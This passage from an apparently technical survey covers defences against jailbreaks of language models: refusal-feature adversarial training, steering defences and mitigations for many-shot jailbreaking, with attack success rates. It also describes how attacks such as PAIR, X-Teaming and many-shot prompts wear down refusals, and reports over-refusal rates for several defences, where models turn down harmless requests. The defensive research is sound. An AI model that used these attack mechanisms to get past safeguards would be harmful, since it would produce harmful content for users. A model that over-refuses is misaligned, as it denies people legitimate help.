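In these results, training on single-message attacks also gave some protection in long conversations, but it was often weak. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, a single-turn attack, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while that of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell only from 76% to 66%. X-Teaming's success rate fell more on the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 62%.

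### Disturbing activations instead of writing prompts

Many jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction inside a model. Yu and colleagues used this to simulate attacks without writing any. Their method, refusal-feature adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and calculate the refusal direction $r$ at each layer.
2. For a random share $p$ of the harmful requests, remove that direction from the activations while the model processes the request.
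3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway.
4. Train it on the remaining harmful requests, with refusals, and on harmless requests, with helpful answers, leaving the activations alone.

Removing the direction from an activation $h$ gives

$$
h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}
$$

In an invented example with two components, suppose that $h=(3,1)$ and the refusal direction lies along the first component. Then $h'=(0,1)$, and the model has to learn to refuse from whatever the second component reveals about harm. The loss combines the three kinds of example:

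$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\bigl[p\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x;h') + (1-p)\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]
$$

Here $y$ is a refusal in the first term and a helpful answer in the second. In normal use, nothing is removed from the activations.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary refusal training on the same examples: 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless look-alikes. They also tested older kinds of adversarial training. R2D2 searches for optimised strings during training, continuous adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, and latent adversarial training does the same at deeper layers. The ASRs below are averages over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) and human-written jailbreaks:

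| Method | Forward / backward passes per update | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | – | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 / 1 | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 12.4% | 27.2% | – |
| Continuous adversarial training | 11 / 11 | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11 / 11 | 9.0% | – | – |
| Refusal-feature training | 1.5 / 1 | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

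On Llama, training on ordinary refusals did not change how often these jailbreaks succeeded, but training on the same refusals with the direction removed halved their success rate. This added no new attack prompts to the data, so a model can become more robust to disguises without seeing more of them.

Coverage still matters because the refusal direction is calculated from a set of example requests. Some optimised strings continued to work by pushing the model into Italian or very informal English. Yu and colleagues link this to the narrow range of language in the harmless requests they used to calculate the direction, and recommend a more diverse set.

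Removing one direction also simulates only one kind of internal change. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a way to simulate many. An inner step takes activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and, without using any example jailbreaks, searches for directions that move them into states resembling successful attacks. An outer step trains a small steering mechanism to push these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests largely unchanged. The mechanism then runs whenever the model is used.

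In tests on three models, attacks from six classic jailbreak families mostly had success rates below 5%. As training continued, the simulated states covered more of the internal directions found in real jailbreaks, which the paper gives as a reason for the growing robustness. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that internal coverage is a better guide for choosing training examples than variety of text. But classic attacks are a limited test, because their designers weren't trying to avoid this kind of defence.

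### Attacks that training only delays

In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that its effectiveness follows a power law:

$$
-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\bigr] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K
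$$

A lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets how resistant the model is when the prompt has few examples, $\alpha$ sets how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the lowest level the value can approach. In an invented case with $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the value falls to 1, a typical probability of about 37%, at 100 examples. To reach the same value, the attacker needs 400 examples if training doubles $C$, or 10,000 if it instead halves $\alpha$.

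Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. Both this training and reinforcement learning raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ largely unchanged, so attacks needed more examples but could still succeed. An attacker can also offset some of this increase by combining many-shot prompts with another jailbreak. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt worked much better in one test. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2% without any training, but the researchers did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use.

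In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, some of them many-shot attacks with refusals or polite replies. In half of the attacks, they replaced the markers that show who is speaking with varied imitations. After fine-tuning, lengthening the prompt raised the likelihood of harmful answers less, and on three of four test sets it did not raise it at all.

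The improvement extended to harmful requests from two sources not used in training. On one of them, the share of appropriate answers under the longest attacks rose from 71% to 99%. Over-refusal also fell, but judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their result to the varied markers, and say that the model did not generalise beyond its training set without them. But the two studies also tested different ranges of attack length. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and tested with no more than 48. Their result shows that training can remove the weakness within the lengths it covers, which doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues' finding about longer prompts.

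Llama-3.1-8B had a context of 8,192 tokens in these experiments. On the one test set where adding examples still made attacks more effective, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept much longer prompts. A guard that checks the answer avoids part of the problem, because it can detect a harmful answer regardless of the prompt's length. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot attacks among those their output guard mitigates.

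### Costs in over-refusal and compute

A guard adds computation to every exchange, while generating attacks during training adds none once the model is in use.

| Method | Effect on harmless prompts | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' guard | Very small rise in refusals of ordinary prompts | 1,000 generated attacks per strategy, plus a guard in use |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Refusals up 0.38 points on real traffic | 23.7% more per answer |
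| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% of real traffic flagged | Over 40 times less than a single large guard |
| DARWIN | Passes 80.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests | Up to 20 attack attempts per training prompt, plus a guard in use |
| Self-RedTeam (Qwen2.5-14B) | XSTest prompts answered: 95.6% before, 96.3% after | 44–48% more training time than fixed attacks, without general SFT |
| Refusal-feature training (Llama-3 8B) | XSTest prompts answered: 97.2% before, 97.6% after | 50% more forward passes in training |

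The figures for harmless prompts come from very different tests. Real traffic contains few requests that look dangerous, so a guard can flag only 0.05% of it and still block many of the chemistry students who use the system. JailbreakBench's harmless requests were written to be close to harmful topics, so DARWIN's 80.0% comes from a much harder test. XSTest is also designed to be difficult, but Yu and colleagues trained on 150 of its prompts and tested on others from the same collection, so their low over-refusal may not extend to other harmless prompts that look harmful.

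Over-refusal can vary widely between implementations of the same method. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a Llama-3 8B model with latent adversarial training answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, the share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Differences in training settings or data probably explain this, since the two base models differ only slightly.
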